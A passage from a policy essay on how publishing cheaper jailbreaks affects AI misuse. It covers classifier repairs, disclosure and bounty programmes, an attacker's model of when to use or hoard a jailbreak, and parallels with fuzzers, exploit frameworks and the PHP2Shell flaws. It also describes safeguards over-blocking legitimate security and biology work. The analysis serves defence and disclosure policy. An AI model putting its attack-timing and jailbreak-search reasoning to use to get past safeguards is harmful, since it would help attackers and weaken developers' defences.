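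An 11-month head start does matter where it applies. If open models take about a year to catch up with a new closed model, a jailbreak of the closed model is worth most during that year. At the 13-fold rate, an attacker with $1,000 would have to wait until the eleventh month to afford a $10,000 jailbreak, just before an open model made it unnecessary. A tenfold saving on the first day would give that attacker almost a year of extra use. The same saving is worth almost nothing for abilities that open models already have.

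### Who gives up

All these figures describe what testers paid, but whether the cost holds attackers back depends on how they react to it. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, argues that an attacker whom one model refuses is "unlikely to give up and walk away" and will probably try several others. The outcome then depends on which happens first, according to the post: the attacker finds a weak enough model, settles for something less harmful, or attracts the attention of security staff. That is plausible, but the post gives no figures for how often each happens.

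Known cases of misuse can't show how many attackers give up. Timm and colleagues cite people who used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, a terrorist group that used them in its daily operations, and state hackers. These people all got help from the models, whereas someone who tried for an afternoon and lost interest leaves no victim or police file. A list of known cases would therefore make attackers look persistent even if most of them gave up.

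Developers' logs would be a better source, since they can contain failed attempts. But when an account makes ten suspicious requests and then goes quiet, the user may have given up, found a weaker model, or only been curious. A company that made its model much harder to jailbreak could count how many such accounts stopped trying, but it would need other companies' records to learn how many users had switched to their models. Those records would still miss people who switched to a model they had downloaded, because nobody keeps logs of that use.

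## Can defenders repair a published weakness in time?

A published jailbreak also shows the developer what to fix. If the developer blocks a cheaper version within days, few attackers will have had time to use it, but if nobody ever blocks it, attackers keep benefiting from the saving for as long as the model is worth misusing.

### Who gains from publication

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined when publishing risky research increases misuse and when it reduces it. They were responding to a debate that began in 2019, when OpenAI held back its GPT-2 language model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Researchers who released similar models argued that attackers could build their own anyway and that defenders needed something to study. These arguments came from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted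 that they held for AI in general.

For attackers, the first condition is whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from each other. They can already get the basic method of a known jailbreak, so a paper on a cheaper version gives them only the saving. They might find some savings by trial and error, such as a shorter prompt, but they are much less likely to come up with a faster mathematical method like the one from Spotify's researchers.

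Researchers sometimes say that their paper makes little difference because somebody else would soon have published the same result, or because it adds only slightly to earlier work. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard both points and have researchers ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That question is hard for efficiency research to answer because nearly every paper adds only a little, but the savings multiply across papers.

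Attackers must also be able to use what they read. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not skilled enough to have discovered it. A paper that explains a speed-up without releasing code helps only people who can write the code themselves, some of whom could have worked out the speed-up on their own. A one-click tool also helps people with almost no skill. A publication is less useful to attackers if it leaves out something they need. A jailbreak prompt may be enough to get an answer, but committing a serious crime usually takes more than that.

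Defenders gain from a publication that gives them a new idea for a defence or alerts them to a danger they didn't know about. The developer has probably heard of the original jailbreak. If it has blocked the original, the same block will often stop the cheaper version, and if the cheaper version gets through, the developer learns of a gap in its defence. If the developer hasn't blocked the original, a cheaper version mainly adds urgency, since a company that ignored a $5,000 attack may take a $50 one more seriously.

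The remaining conditions are how many people will work on a fix, whether an effective one exists and how easily it spreads. Software does well on all three, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. Locks are much harder to fix. Locksmiths called a researcher irresponsible for showing, in 2003, how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building.

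Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse on balance in a sizeable share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave aside the other benefits of open science. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals have imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone, and people can't easily stop relying on voices to recognise colleagues.

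A jailbreak exploits a safeguard that the developer designed, which is easier to change. On a hosted model, which people use through the developer's own service, one repair covers every user at once, so this reason for pessimism mostly doesn't apply. However, a jailbreak repair usually just makes the attack less likely to work, whereas a software patch normally removes the flaw.

### How developers repair jailbreaks

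Retraining a classifier is usually the quickest technical repair because it leaves the main model unchanged. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a classifier can learn from very few examples. They used six kinds of jailbreak and three models of the time, each with a classifier that checked incoming requests. For each kind of jailbreak, they had another AI model write 1,000 imitations of one successful example, aimed at a range of harmful requests. They then retrained the classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests.

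The retrained classifier cut the success rate more than 240-fold for jailbreaks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for altered versions. Across both groups, adding the imitations to the original training examples lowered the success rate from about 12 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

The figure for altered versions is more relevant here, because a cheaper jailbreak is usually an altered version of an old one. If attempts are independent, a 15-fold fall in the success rate means an attacker needs 15 times as many attempts. If each attempt with the altered version costs a tenth as much, a success costs only 1.5 times what it did before the repair. With a 240-fold fall, it would still cost 24 times as much. An efficiency improvement can therefore cancel most of the benefit of a repair that generalises poorly.

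Real attackers may do better than these results suggest. Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, whereas an attacker can keep changing a prompt until it gets past the new classifier. Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer, at least after the model has given it.

They expect rapid repair to work best when developers spot jailbreaks early and update their systems quickly, and when a single failure does little damage. It would work better against a fraud that needs hundreds of answers than against a weapon that needs three. Early detection is easier if most people who find jailbreaks are harmless and use similar methods to criminals. This is one reason to publish attack tools, since a red team that uses the same tools as criminals will tend to find the same weaknesses.

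Developers can also retrain the model itself to refuse. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that OpenAI added new training against jailbreaks and checked the model against those found in earlier rounds of testing. Checks like these should catch an old jailbreak that starts working again on a new model. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Developers can restrict or ban accounts without understanding the jailbreak, but the same person can come back with a new account.

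Anthropic needed up to 18 days to deal with the technique in the Amazon report, even though a government order was keeping its model off the market. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic now promises to start preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. But copying a published prompt takes minutes, so attackers will usually have some time to use it before it is fixed. Telling the developer before publishing can remove that gap.

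### What repairs cost other users

A classifier that blocks more attacks often blocks more harmless requests too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers refused 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic and added 23 per cent to computing costs. The January 2026 version flagged 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic.

The newer design was also harder to break. Testers found about 19 serious weaknesses per million queries in the older system and about nine in an early version of the new one. They found four universal jailbreaks for the older system, which took an average of 27 hours each, and one for the early version of the new system, which took 100 hours. Defenders also make their systems more efficient. The finished system needed less than a fortieth of the computation that the early version did.

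The disruption is much greater for people who work in sensitive fields. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the overall disruption. But a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK saw the safeguards block legitimate security prompts far more often. Both can be right, because security work may make up a small share of sessions. If it makes up 2 per cent and half of those sessions trigger a block, they add only one percentage point to the average, even though security workers are blocked in half their sessions.

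Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company later narrowed the block. Over several weeks, it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. The update cut biology-related blocks by about 85 per cent. The system still sends questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

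These drawbacks count against publishing cheap variants freely. If a developer responds to a variant by widening a block, more harmless requests get blocked, even if no criminal would ever have used the variant. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers publish how often their safeguards block harmless prompts as well as how well they resist attack. With both figures, outsiders could tell a precise repair from one that blocks more of everything.

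### Models that nobody can repair

The Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone download its models' weights, the numbers a model learned in training. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026. The model refused every plain harmful request. An unmodified public jailbreak for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, then worked on every request after about 15 minutes of effort. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. By contrast, The Hacker News reports that one of Anthropic's outside partners tested Fable 5 with single requests for help with cyberattacks and found that it withstood 30 public jailbreak techniques.

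FAR.AI ran its tests through DeepSeek's own online service, so the result shows that DeepSeek had left open a known weakness that it could have blocked. Downloaded copies are a separate and more permanent problem, because DeepSeek can't block jailbreaks on them.

Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer can publish a safer version but can't delete the old files or make anyone replace them. Adding a classifier to the developer's online service doesn't help either, because people who run the model on their own computers don't have to use one. In one way this is worse than the master-key problem, because a building's owner wants better locks, while someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has every reason to keep the version that is easiest to break.

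When a jailbreak is published for a model with released weights, the developer can't repair the copies already in circulation. Publishing it may still help the developer with the next model or warn a company that plans to build a product on the current one. Struppek and colleagues give similar reasons for FAR.AI's practice of telling the wider community about weaknesses that developers can't or won't fix.

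An efficiency improvement for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would keep working for as long as copies of the model's files exist, but it could save an attacker at most 15 minutes. The concern is greater for a future open model with safeguards strong enough to take weeks to break. A method that cut that work to an afternoon would be valuable to attackers, and nobody could withdraw it once it was published.

### Telling the developer first

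Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer about a weakness first and publishing after an agreed time for repair. It requires someone at the company to receive the report. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) either excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws or had no such programme.

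| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak, August 2026 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants only, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Bounty for the same kinds of weapon | The same |
| Anthropic | Channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to all, unpaid, publication allowed once both sides agree the timing |
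| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | None stated |

Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, tried the last of these in October 2025. The report described a universal jailbreak and included evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence, because a record of known dangers could later help someone prove negligence. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and the results from Peng and colleagues support their view, at least for jailbreaks that resemble known ones.

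Developers that accept reports grade them privately, and a finding that one company considers serious may barely interest another. Their agreements with researchers can also stop a researcher from warning a second company that the same jailbreak affects its models. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. Secrecy protects the public while a repair is under way, but afterwards it seems to protect only the company's reputation.

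Barton-Cooper and Gleave want these agreements to cover harmful answers and full prompts, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms once the weakness is repaired or a set period ends. They also call for published grading rules, year-round reporting channels and more sharing of jailbreak data between developers. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. The clearing house would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected developer at once, arrange a limited period of secrecy, and then credit and pay the finder. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already passes reports to CERT/CC, but developers can ignore them.

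The clearing house would also publish how long each developer takes to fix its models. Those figures would show directly whether repairs arrive in time.

People can earn money by finding jailbreaks. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a novel universal jailbreak that reveals detailed biological information. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading models. 0DIN, an independent bounty programme for AI systems, claims it already had eleven ways past Fable 5's safeguards when one jailbreak made headlines in June. For comparison, OpenAI's bug bounty now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

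This system is poorly suited to efficiency improvements. Anthropic's bounty rewards new jailbreaks according to how detailed and accurate their answers are. A method that gets the same answers from a known jailbreak for a tenth of the cost would presumably earn little or nothing. Its inventor can still publish a paper on it, and so has more incentive to publish than to report it privately.

Testing organisations set their own disclosure rules. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce promises developers advance notice of a weakness if malicious users could gain "meaningful uplift" from it and a feasible fix exists. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks among these weaknesses but treats most other problems with safeguards as flaws in behaviour. A cheaper universal jailbreak for a hosted model would seem to qualify if lower cost counts as uplift, but the policy does not settle whether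 it does.

Some testing doesn't need to be public. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased versions of its biological safeguards and switched off individual layers so that the Institute's team could look for universal jailbreaks. A faster attack helps with this kind of testing, and its inventor could share it with a few such teams without publishing the code.

### Attackers who wait

Repairs also give attackers a reason to hide their jailbreaks. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, argues that an attacker with a strong jailbreak may save it for a more capable model. Using it now could let defenders discover it and repair the weakness, but waiting risks somebody else finding it first.

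The essay turns this into a simple model. A jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months, so the chance that it still works after *d* months is 2^(−*d*/*h*). Models double in capability every *t* months, and each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. The expected value of waiting *d* months is then

*W*(*d*) = 2^(−*d*/*h*) × (1 + *d*/*t*).

Each extra month of waiting adds 1/*t* to the value of a working jailbreak, while the risk of losing it takes away a fraction of about ln 2/*h* of the total. The two effects balance when 1/*t* = (ln 2/*h*) × (1 + *d*/*t*), which gives

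best delay = *h*/ln 2 − *t*,

or zero if the result is negative. For *t*, the essay uses 4.3 months, METR's estimate of how quickly the length of task that AI models can complete is doubling.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | under a day | 99% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
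| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |

If this is right, the attacks that developers see today make their safeguards look stronger than they are, because attackers are still holding back the best jailbreaks. It also suggests that cheap public search would help, since more testers should find the hidden jailbreaks sooner. Cutting the half-life from 12 months to six would shorten the attacker's best delay from 13 months to 4.4 and reduce the jailbreak's expected value to the attacker by about a third.

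Cheap search shortens a jailbreak's half-life more when discovery by testers accounts for more of the risk that it stops working. Suppose a jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months, with a tenth of that risk coming from testers who happen to find it and the rest from changes to the model. If search became ten times cheaper and testers found ten times as much, the total risk would rise by 90 per cent. The half-life would fall to 6.3 months and the best delay to 4.8 months. If testers accounted for only a hundredth of the risk, the half-life would still be 11 months and the best delay nearly a year.

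Testers are unlikely to find exactly the same prompt, given the 100 million combinations that FAR.AI counted. They don't have to, because a classifier trained on one example also blocks many similar prompts. There is some evidence that automation also helps testers find jailbreaks. In Anthropic's bounty program, no participant got detailed answers to every question with a single jailbreak against an intermediate version of its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that expert testers outside the bounty did find such universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

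But a cheaper version of a known jailbreak mostly searches for kinds of attack that developers already know about. The jailbreaks most worth hiding probably work in some other way, so a faster search for familiar ones may never find them. The search also helps defenders only if testers report what they find and developers act on it. The jailbreak for DeepSeek V3.2 was public and still worked on the next model, so users could have kept using it without hiding it.

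Cheaper search also gives attackers less reason to save a jailbreak. If replacing it costs $1,000 instead of $10,000, they may use it now and look for another later. Developers would then see the attack sooner, while models are less capable, but they would probably see more attacks too.

The model's predictions also depend heavily on how value grows. The essay assumes equal steps, so $100 of illicit profit becomes $200 after one doubling of capability and $300 after two. If profit doubled each time instead, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life above 4.3 months would gain by waiting indefinitely, and one with a shorter half-life would do best to attack at once. Cheap search would then affect the timing only if it pushed the half-life below 4.3 months. Many criminals also need income this month, which the model leaves out. States and other well-funded groups are more likely to be able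 to wait, but they have the least need for a cheaper public tool.

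## What exploit tools, fuzzers and penetration-testing software have shown

Jailbreaks are only a few years old, so there is little record of how making them cheaper affects misuse, but software security has a much longer history. Since the 1990s, programmers have released tools that find flaws, package known attacks or imitate intruders, and people have argued about them much as they now argue about jailbreaks. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, describes critics who say that free attack tools arm criminals and spare them the cost of developing their own. Supporters reply that the tools help people learn and let them test their own defences.

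### Fuzzers

A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on automatically generated inputs and records which ones make it crash. A crash often points to a flaw that an attacker could use. Around 1990, Barton Miller and students at the University of Wisconsin fed random characters to standard Unix programs, and between a quarter and a third of them crashed or froze.

Programs reject most random inputs at once, so these inputs rarely get far into the code. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, searches more efficiently by recording which parts of the code each input reaches. It keeps any input that reaches a new part, makes small changes to it and tries again. In 2014 Zalewski started AFL on an image-reading program with a file containing only the word "hello". About six hours later, AFL had built a valid image file without any information about the format.

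AFL is a close parallel to a more efficient jailbreak search. It looked for the same kinds of flaws as earlier fuzzers but needed far less computing power to find them, and anyone could download it.

Google has run fuzzers on open-source software since 2016 through a free service, OSS-Fuzz. The service reports each flaw privately to the program's maintainers, who normally have 90 days to fix it before the details become public. By May 2025, according to Google, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects.

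Attackers don't report the flaws they find with fuzzers, so nobody has a similar count for them. Google's figures therefore can't prove that fuzzing helps defenders more than attackers, but they show that defenders can use cheap searches to find and fix flaws on a large scale. Besides a good tool, this took computing that Google paid for and people on the projects who could write the fixes.

Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk's *Fuzzing* (2020), a study of nearly 300 open-source programs, shows that a fuzzer with twice as many machines finds the same flaws in half the time, but needs exponentially more machines to find steadily more flaws in a fixed time. This suggests how defenders might keep an advantage as fuzzers get faster.

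Suppose, with invented figures, that each doubling of effort reveals one more flaw. A maintainer who uses 1,024 machine-days finds ten flaws, and an attacker who uses 64 finds six. If a new fuzzer works ten times faster, each of them finds about three more. The attacker now has nine, still fewer than the maintainer found with the old fuzzer. If both find the easiest flaws first and the maintainer fixes them, the attacker gains nothing. But if no defender has fuzzed the program, the attacker can use all nine.

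### Exploit frameworks

A fuzzer looks for unknown flaws, whereas an exploit framework packages attacks on public ones. In April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released an early relative of exploit frameworks called SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks). It scanned the computers on a network for known weaknesses and explained them on web pages, but it didn't break in. Many people feared that beginners would use it for a wave of break-ins, and Farmer lost a job at Silicon Graphics over it.

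No such wave followed, but the release didn't get administrators to close the holes quickly either. In late 1996 Farmer ran simple tests on about 2,200 internet hosts and found that nearly two-thirds of the prominent ones, such as those of banks and newspapers, had serious potential weaknesses.

Metasploit, which H. D. Moore started in 2003, also carries out the attack. Exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in, used to come as separate scripts that each worked differently. Metasploit separates the exploit from the payload, the code that runs once the attacker is in, so a user can pick one of each from a list. A library of 100 exploits and 20 payloads could offer up to 2,000 attacks from 120 pieces of code. FAR.AI combined jailbreak techniques in much the same way.

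A skilled programmer with the published details of a flaw could do anything that the Metasploit framework does, but the framework reduces the skill and time needed each time. Defenders benefit too, since an administrator can run the same attack before and after installing a patch to check that it works.

### Cobalt Strike and its pirated copies

Other tools imitate what an intruder does after breaking in. *SoK*, a survey of open-source attack simulators by Zilberman, Puzis and colleagues, lists smaller red teams and lower testing costs among the reasons for using them. The best-known commercial simulator is Cobalt Strike, which Raphael Mudge released in 2012. It lets a tester control compromised computers through hidden software with disguised communications, so the client can find out whether its security staff notice.

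Cobalt Strike's maker, now called Fortra, vets its customers and charges thousands of dollars a year for a licence. Criminals avoided both obstacles by using pirated copies, and vetting buyers does little good once a fully working copy has leaked. According to Microsoft, ransomware linked to pirated copies had been used in more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries by 2023.

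On 31 March 2023, a federal court in New York let Microsoft, Fortra and the healthcare security group Health-ISAC disrupt the servers behind the pirated copies. Their claims included copyright infringement, which would not help against a tool that its author gives away. In June 2024, police from several countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, sent hosting companies a list of 690 internet addresses linked to criminal use. The companies had taken 593 offline by the end of the week. In March 2025, Fortra said the number of unauthorised copies it saw had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. It also said takedowns took less than a week on average in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

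Attacks may have fallen by less than the 80 per cent drop in pirated copies, because some criminals had begun moving to free alternatives such as Sliver even before the court order. Trend Micro's *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States* describes growing criminal use of testers' tools in general. The takedowns still forced criminals to keep replacing servers or learn new software. Removing one jailbreak tool would probably have a similar effect as long as others remained available.

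### Who gained from public attack code

The most detailed figures come from Kenna Security, which helped companies decide which flaws to fix first, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. The first report in their series, *Prioritization to Prediction*, found public exploit code for 23 per cent of flaws and observed attacks on 2 per cent. Flaws with exploit code were seven times as likely to be attacked as those without. These figures imply that attackers exploited about 6 per cent of the flaws with public code and just under 1 per cent of the others.

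The number of detected attacks also rose fivefold when exploit code came out. The code may not have caused the increase, because researchers tend to write exploits for important flaws, which attackers would also choose. But attackers apparently exploited only about 6 per cent of the flaws that had public code.

Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) tracked the timing of patches and attacks for 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had used, out of more than 17,000 made public that year, according to the security company Duo. Organisations fixed half of their vulnerable machines about a month after a patch came out, while attacks took two and a half months to reach half of their eventual spread. When exploit code came out before the patch, the study found that attacks came 47 days earlier and attackers had the advantage in 12 of the 15 months studied,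 compared with nine overall.

A larger study, Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021), found an even bigger difference using data on 13 million machines at nearly 500 organisations. When exploit code was released before the patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier, and the two firms concluded that the practice harms defenders.

Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?*, a press release for the 2020 report, raises a problem with this reading. Releasing exploit code may help antivirus companies recognise attacks that were already happening undetected. Those attacks would then enter the data only after the release, and the release would appear to have caused them.

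These studies also don't isolate the effect of making a known attack more efficient. Exploit code released before a patch most resembles a new jailbreak that someone publishes without telling the developer. The closest equivalent to a more efficient jailbreak would be a better exploit for an old flaw, and the no-patch comparison doesn't separate such exploits from others.

How much the results varied with the speed of repair probably applies more directly. Organisations fixed half of their Google and Microsoft vulnerabilities in about 22 days but took roughly 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP. Repairs stayed ahead of attacks in all 24 months studied for Google and Microsoft products, but in only three months for those of Siemens and WordPress. Publishing attack code may therefore be fairly safe for a product that is updated quickly but dangerous for one that isn't.

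Litvak, who worked at the security company Intezer, studied attack tools rather than individual flaws. In the abstract for the talk *The OST map*, Litvak writes that little research had supported either side of the argument over free tools. According to Information Security Buzz (2020), Litvak searched malware samples and security reports for signs of 129 free attack tools. The groups in the study ranged from low-level gangs to elite financial criminals and state-backed hackers.

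In its 2020 report on the research, ZDNet said that all of these kinds of attackers had widely adopted free tools but rarely took up those that required deeper understanding. Litvak suggested that researchers deliberately make their code more complicated to discourage criminals. This supports the view that packaging an attack for beginners matters. But the study doesn't measure uplift, because the map records only what attackers used. Without the free tools, some might have written or bought their own.

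Shared tools can also make attackers easier to detect. In The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights*, Litvak describes writing detection rules that recognise the code of public attack tools inside malware. Intezer searched for one such piece of code and found many almost undetected samples from Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Developers could similarly train classifiers on the output of a popular jailbreak tool, which would make criminals who used the tool unchanged easier to catch than those who wrote their own prompts.

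### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs some 70 per cent of websites, provided a recent test of how quickly disclosure leads to attacks. The flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an outsider run commands on a server. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces one of them to a security audit in 2024. PHP's maintainers knew of no way to break in with it and worried that a fix would disrupt other software, so work on the fix kept stalling.

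On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported the flaws. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that Calif had developed working exploits with the help of AI. The maintainers made the fix their top priority and released it 71 days later. The private report of a working attack achieved more in ten weeks than the earlier warning had in two years, which is good evidence that demonstrating an attack can push a developer to act.

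The maintainers gave large hosting companies the patches in advance, but rumours spread on social media two days before the release, and Calif mistakenly published a video that revealed some details. The PHP Foundation also accused another company of releasing the fix early, which would have let attackers study it before most users could install it. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempted attacks came on 17 October, four days before the patches.

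Attackers then made a great many attempts, but very few seem to have succeeded. The figures below come from Greig's *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (2026), SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, and Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026).

| What observers counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
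| Exposed PHP services on affected versions, 22 October | over 41 million | Greig |
| Exposed services on a fixed version, 22 October | about 1 million | Greig |
| Attack requests to one laboratory's sensors by 26 October | over 50,000 | SC Media UK |
| Addresses that sent them | over 600 | SC Media UK |
| Successful attacks on one researcher's decoy servers | 35 | SC Media UK |
| Real servers taken over in one campaign | 25 | Dream |

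The 35 successes came on decoys deliberately configured to favour the attacker. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), which uses a different network of sensors, counted 1,187 addresses making attempts over five days. New addresses appeared at a steady rate of about 130 a day from Friday to Sunday. If somebody had released a reliable exploit that weekend, the rate would probably have jumped.

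Faulty public exploits probably explain the calm better than patching does, since only about one in 42 exposed services used a fixed version the day after the release. One specialist told Greig that many of the exploits were "garbage and nonfunctional". Most worked only in a laboratory because ordinary servers randomize memory locations, which makes this kind of flaw hard to use. VulnCheck, a security firm, found a way past that protection. Calif and Trail of Bits also had working exploits, but neither had released one, according to Sanabria, a security practitioner.

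Hundreds of would-be attackers therefore knew about the flaws and could use scanners to find servers to target, but they had no reliable tool for the attack itself. Their position was similar to that of the fraudster who gives up after an afternoon. This is also a good reason to count packaged tools as uplift, because an easy exploit would have given those people something the public description did not.

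Capable attackers didn't need the package. Dream, a security company, found a campaign by suspected Chinese hackers who had built their own exploit and combined it with a flaw in Linux. Dream's researchers say the group started with about 19,000 exposed firewalls and narrowed them to 240 targets (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). It broke into about a tenth of them, mostly on 23 and 24 October, two to three days after the patches. On almost all of these, it only left itself a way back in, then concentrated on servers linked to the US government. Palo Alto Networks, which makes the firewalls, confirmed attacks on a small number of customers (Jones, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*).

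Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reports that no WordPress site had been compromised through the flaws by the end of October. But successful attacks can stay hidden, and early reports were unreliable in both directions. Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, notes that Palo Alto's researchers withdrew a claim linking the flaws to a break-in at a European government agency. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted. Whittaker credits the advance patching and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit.

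A case from three months earlier went very differently. Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026) describes an unrelated pair of WordPress flaws, which another security firm disclosed on 17 July. Public attack tools appeared within hours, scanning began immediately, and Elastic soon saw signs of the attack on customers' systems. The two cases differ in other ways too, but they suggest that the time from disclosure to attack depends heavily on whether someone can quickly write a working tool.

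The broken PHP code and the WordPress tools also make the figures from Kenna and Cyentia harder to interpret, because a study that only records whether exploit code exists would treat them the same. Sanabria cites recent research by Root Evidence suggesting that public exploit code is a poor guide to whether criminals have a working exploit.

### The nearest jailbreak counterparts

Most of the software tools have a fairly close counterpart in jailbreak research.

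| Software tool | Nearest jailbreak work | What both make cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| AFL and OSS-Fuzz | Automatic search for prompts that defeat a safeguard | Finding an attack that works |
| SATAN | Fixed test suites, such as the MLCommons benchmark | Checking many systems for known weaknesses |
| Metasploit | Jailbreak Foundry and Paper2Skill | Running a published attack without rebuilding it |
| Cobalt Strike | Private toolkits for testers, such as FAR.AI's | Imitating a skilled attacker |

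Of these tools, Cobalt Strike is the least like a jailbreak toolkit, because it is used after a break-in rather than to carry one out. The two are similar mainly because their makers try to restrict them to authorised testers, so a leaked copy of either could cause similar problems.

The comparison with fuzzers is weaker than it looks, because a fuzzer's crashes can lead to separate flaws that maintainers can remove for good, while a faster jailbreak search often just finds new prompts for a known weakness. Such a search would therefore probably help defenders less than OSS-Fuzz, which helped to fix 13,000 vulnerabilities. The example of the maintainer with ten flaws also doesn't hold for jailbreaks, since blocking ten prompts may leave thousands of variants that work.

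Metasploit is a better comparison for most efficiency improvements, since it reuses known attacks and mainly reduces the skill and time they require. But repeating an exploit on a patched server gains an attacker nothing, whereas each extra attempt on a partly repaired model is another chance to succeed, so attempts that take little effort remain useful for longer.

Repairs spread even faster on hosted models than in Google and Microsoft products. For many jailbreaks, the main repair is a filter such as a classifier. CrowdSec used a similar filter as a stopgap for the PHP flaws, blocking hostile requests before they reached the server. It was ready almost four hours before the official fix.

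Downloaded models are more like old copies of PHP. Greig reports that at least 758,000 of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP had versions that no longer receive patches, and the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never be patched. The owners of those systems usually have a reason to upgrade, unlike people who downloaded a model to misuse it.

Permission also separates testers from criminals much less clearly for jailbreaks than for computer break-ins. The owner of a computer can agree to a test, and an attack without that agreement is normally a crime in itself. With a hosted model, the developer can give permission, but the people at risk from misuse are mostly outsiders who have no say. With a downloaded model, neither a tester nor a criminal needs anyone's permission to run a jailbreak on their own machine.

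### What laws and platform rules turn on

Laws on attack tools have to distinguish an administrator who runs Metasploit from an intruder who does. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, does so mainly through intent. It requires countries to criminalise making or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access, if the person intends it to be used for such an offence. Making or distributing such a program without that intent is not enough. The article excludes tools for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

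Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to make or adapt a program intending somebody to use it for hacking, or to supply one believing that somebody is likely to. The section has no explicit exception for authorised testing, which worried security professionals when Parliament passed it in 2006. Making a program faster or easier to use could matter indirectly, because someone who turns an awkward research program into a one-click tool may find it harder to deny believing that criminals would use it.

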